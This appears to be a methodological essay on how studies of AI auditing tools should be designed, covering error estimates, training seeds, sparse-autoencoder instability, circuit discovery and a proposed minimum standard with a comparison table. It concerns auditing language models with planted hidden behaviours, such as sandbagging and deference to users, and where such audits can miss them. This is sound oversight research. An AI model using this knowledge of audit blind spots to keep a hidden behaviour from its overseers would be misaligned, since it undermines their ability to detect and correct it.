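On the 240 models without explanations in *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues report 79.7% ± 2.1 for relevance patching and 75.0% ± 2.3 for the examples alone, with 90% intervals. The lower end of the first interval (77.6) is only 0.3 points above the upper end of the second (77.3), so a reader might conclude that relevance patching's advantage is barely established.

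Much of the width of both intervals comes from differences in the rules' difficulty, which affect both agents' scores. Subtracting one score from the other for each model removes this shared variation. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two standard errors and ρ is the correlation between the scores across models, the standard error of the average difference is

√(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2ρ*s*₁*s*₂).

Here *s*₁ is about 1.27 and *s*₂ about 1.39. If the two agents had audited different models, ρ would be zero and the advantage would be 4.7 ± 3.1 points. Judging by the published averages for each depth, depth alone produces a correlation of about 0.5, which narrows the interval to ± 2.2. The true correlation is probably higher, because both agents also saw the same ten answers from each model. At 0.8 the interval would be ± 1.4. The advantage is therefore well established for models of this kind, although Zhong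 and colleagues report intervals only for each agent's score, not for the difference.

Pairing does not reduce the variation in uplift between behaviours. In AuditBench, adding the Petri transcripts raised the success rate by 38 points on the models that defer to users and lowered it by 36 points on the animal-welfare models. Suppose a tool's uplift has a standard deviation of 20 points between behaviours. With 14 behaviours, the standard error of the average uplift is then 5.3 points, and the true average would have to be about 15 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

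AuditBench is large enough to detect the gains from scaffolding. The typical white-box tool gained about 3 points, which AuditBench is too small to distinguish from no gain or a modest loss. Detecting an average gain of 10 points would take a little over 30 behaviours.

### Data order and training seeds

Researchers are often asked to repeat their training with several seeds. Szablewski and colleagues partly did this for the false facts about cakes, running each of the seven OLMo recipes three times with the training data in a different order each time. They applied activation oracles, the logit lens and steering to the resulting models.

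For almost every recipe, the three scores were close together, and even the exceptions varied much less than the scores did between recipes. The differences between recipes are therefore unlikely to be due to data order, at least for this behaviour. The strength of the behaviour sometimes varied somewhat more. For example, the model trained by DPO on mixed data had an expression rate of 29.7% with one data order and 23.0% with another.

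But the tools generally scored poorly on the cake facts, and scores close to zero have little room to vary. The researchers did not have the resources to repeat the test on the submarine models, where the logit lens worked much better. A tool that sometimes gives a strong reading could be more sensitive to the order of the data.

If the result does hold more widely, a standard that required only repeated seeds would be misleading. Suppose a tool's score has a standard deviation of 20 points between recipes and 3 between seeds. A researcher who trains ten models with one recipe would calculate a standard error of about 1 point, but the average would be uncertain by about 20 points as an estimate of the tool's performance across recipes. A researcher who trains only five models, each with a different recipe, would reduce that uncertainty to about 9 points, yet this study would fail the seeds-only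 standard and the first would pass.

### Seeds in the tools

A white-box tool that has to be trained adds its own randomness. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if the two features' encoder directions and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

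Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in an average one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had accurate descriptions, so an auditor who uses only one autoencoder may miss a meaningful feature that another training run would have found.

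Earlier studies found more agreement between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite it among work that found more than 90% of features shared in GPT-2. The autoencoders in these studies were smaller and used an older design that penalises active features. In the newer comparison, this design also produced more agreement between seeds than TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* now lists instability across seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

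The low overlap may be less serious than it sounds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, which suggests that the autoencoders divided the same information in different ways.

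The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Stable features more often concerned phrases and broader meanings, so a concept such as flattery seems more likely to be stable. But unstable features were also active less often, on about 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A behaviour with a narrow trigger may depend on a rarely active concept, so the features an auditor needs to detect it may be unstable.

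None of the comparisons of auditing tools repeated an autoencoder's training. Using more pretrained autoencoders would not necessarily add seeds. *Pando* used autoencoders from Gemma Scope, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had trained every autoencoder in that collection with the same seed, including those for different layers.

#### Tools with no training of their own

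Circuit discovery looks for the connections in a model that account for a behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) reran it on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using 100 resampled versions of the same dataset and also varying the prompts and settings. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Small changes often produced very different circuits.

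Approximation error was only part of the cause, because the effect of changing each connection varied widely from one input to the next even when the researchers measured it exactly. Gradient-based tools may have the same problem, since they estimate effects on whichever inputs the auditor chooses. In *Pando*, the agent received importance scores from ten inputs, along with their averages.

Averaging over many random variations can make such results repeatable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) combined 1,000 random deletions in each run and repeated this with 40 seeds on 100 classes of images. The average overlap between runs was 0.973. The models were image-recognition models, so the figure may not carry over to language models. A repeatable circuit can also be wrong, because a method with a consistent bias makes the same error in every run.

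### A minimum standard

A study of whether white-box methods add anything needs a black-box baseline with the same budget, to rule out the elicitation confounder. The budget has to include the text that tools return. AuditBench's token limit applied only to what the agent wrote, so replies from scaffolded tools used almost none of it. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for the amount of text in a side experiment on steering. Their investigator normally read both steered and ordinary replies, twice as much text as the black-box version read. When they halved that text to match, the results barely changed, so the extra text did not explain steering's advantage.

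Researchers who compare recipes should match the expression rates. If a model shows its behaviour on 30% of relevant prompts, five such prompts will reveal it at least once 83% of the time. At 10%, the figure is 41%. The number of test prompts limits how closely the rates can be matched. Szablewski and colleagues used 435 prompts and allowed a difference of about 6 points. With that many prompts, the measured rates of two models with the same true rate of 30% could easily differ by 6 points.

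Several training recipes and base models are needed because the rankings change with both. At least one recipe should resemble a developer's own training, or approximate it with less compute by using students of DPO-trained models. Two base models are enough to show that a ranking doesn't hold for every model, but too few to estimate how often it changes.

Researchers should also vary the seed, but not necessarily for every model. Training two or three copies of a few models with different seeds would show whether the variation is as small as it was for the cake facts, provided the tools can detect some of the behaviours. If a tool is itself trained, researchers should train it with several seeds too, especially before concluding that it contains no useful information.

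The study should include enough models with nothing planted to measure false alarms. By the rule of three, 30 such models with no false alarms put the upper limit on the false alarm rate at about 10%. With only three, as in the sandbagging game, rates of up to 63% would be possible even if there were no false alarms. These models should go through similar fine-tuning on harmless data. Otherwise, an auditor could pick out the models with something planted just by detecting fine-tuning.

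Auditors need to be blinded to the planted behaviour because knowing it makes evidence for it easier to recognise. A grader has to know the behaviour, but doesn't need to know which tool produced the guess.

Researchers should hold some behaviours back while they develop the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned theirs on models with six of the 14 behaviours, which leaves eight untouched for testing. In *Pando*, the automated search for a better agent used only the car-buying models without explanations. The final agent's lead over relevance patching was 2.0 points on those models, 1.4 on the other two scenarios and 0.8 on models with false explanations. These differences are within the margin of error, but they are in the direction we would expect if part of the gain was specific to the models used in the search. Choosing the best layer or variant after seeing the scores creates the same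 problem.

A study that met this standard could use fewer audit runs than AuditBench. For example, researchers could plant 32 behaviours in two models each, spreading the recipes and base models evenly among them, and add 30 models with nothing planted. Four runs on each of the 94 models would make 376 runs per tool, compared with AuditBench's 896. Under the earlier assumptions, the standard error of the success rate would fall from 7.1 to 5.3 points. The study would require more training, however, since AuditBench has only 56 models.

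#### How the main studies compare

| Requirement | Anthropic's human auditing game | Taylor and colleagues | Sheshadri and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Szablewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-budget black-box baseline | No: the text-only team also lacked the training data | No | Partly: tool output did not count | Yes | Partly: for steering |
| Matched expression rates | Only one model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
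| Several recipes and base models | No | One base model | Four recipes, one base model | One objective, one base model | Yes |
| Repeated seeds | No | No | No | No | Partly: data order, for one behaviour |
| Models with nothing planted | No | Yes, but only three | No | No | Partly: models with a different behaviour |
| Blinded auditors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: not for the two lenses |
| Held-out behaviours | Yes | Yes | Partly: eight of 14 | Partly: best variants chosen on the same models | No: best layer chosen afterwards |

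Later work can fill some of these gaps without starting again. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with DPO, which added a second training objective to that comparison.

The main weakness in the finding that sparse autoencoders added little is the lack of autoencoders retrained with different seeds, since another run might have learned a more useful feature. This is less of a concern because autoencoders from different developers, trained on different models, did poorly in three separate studies. For the gains from scaffolded prompting and introspection adapters, the lack of tests on models with nothing planted is a bigger weakness than the lack of seeds.
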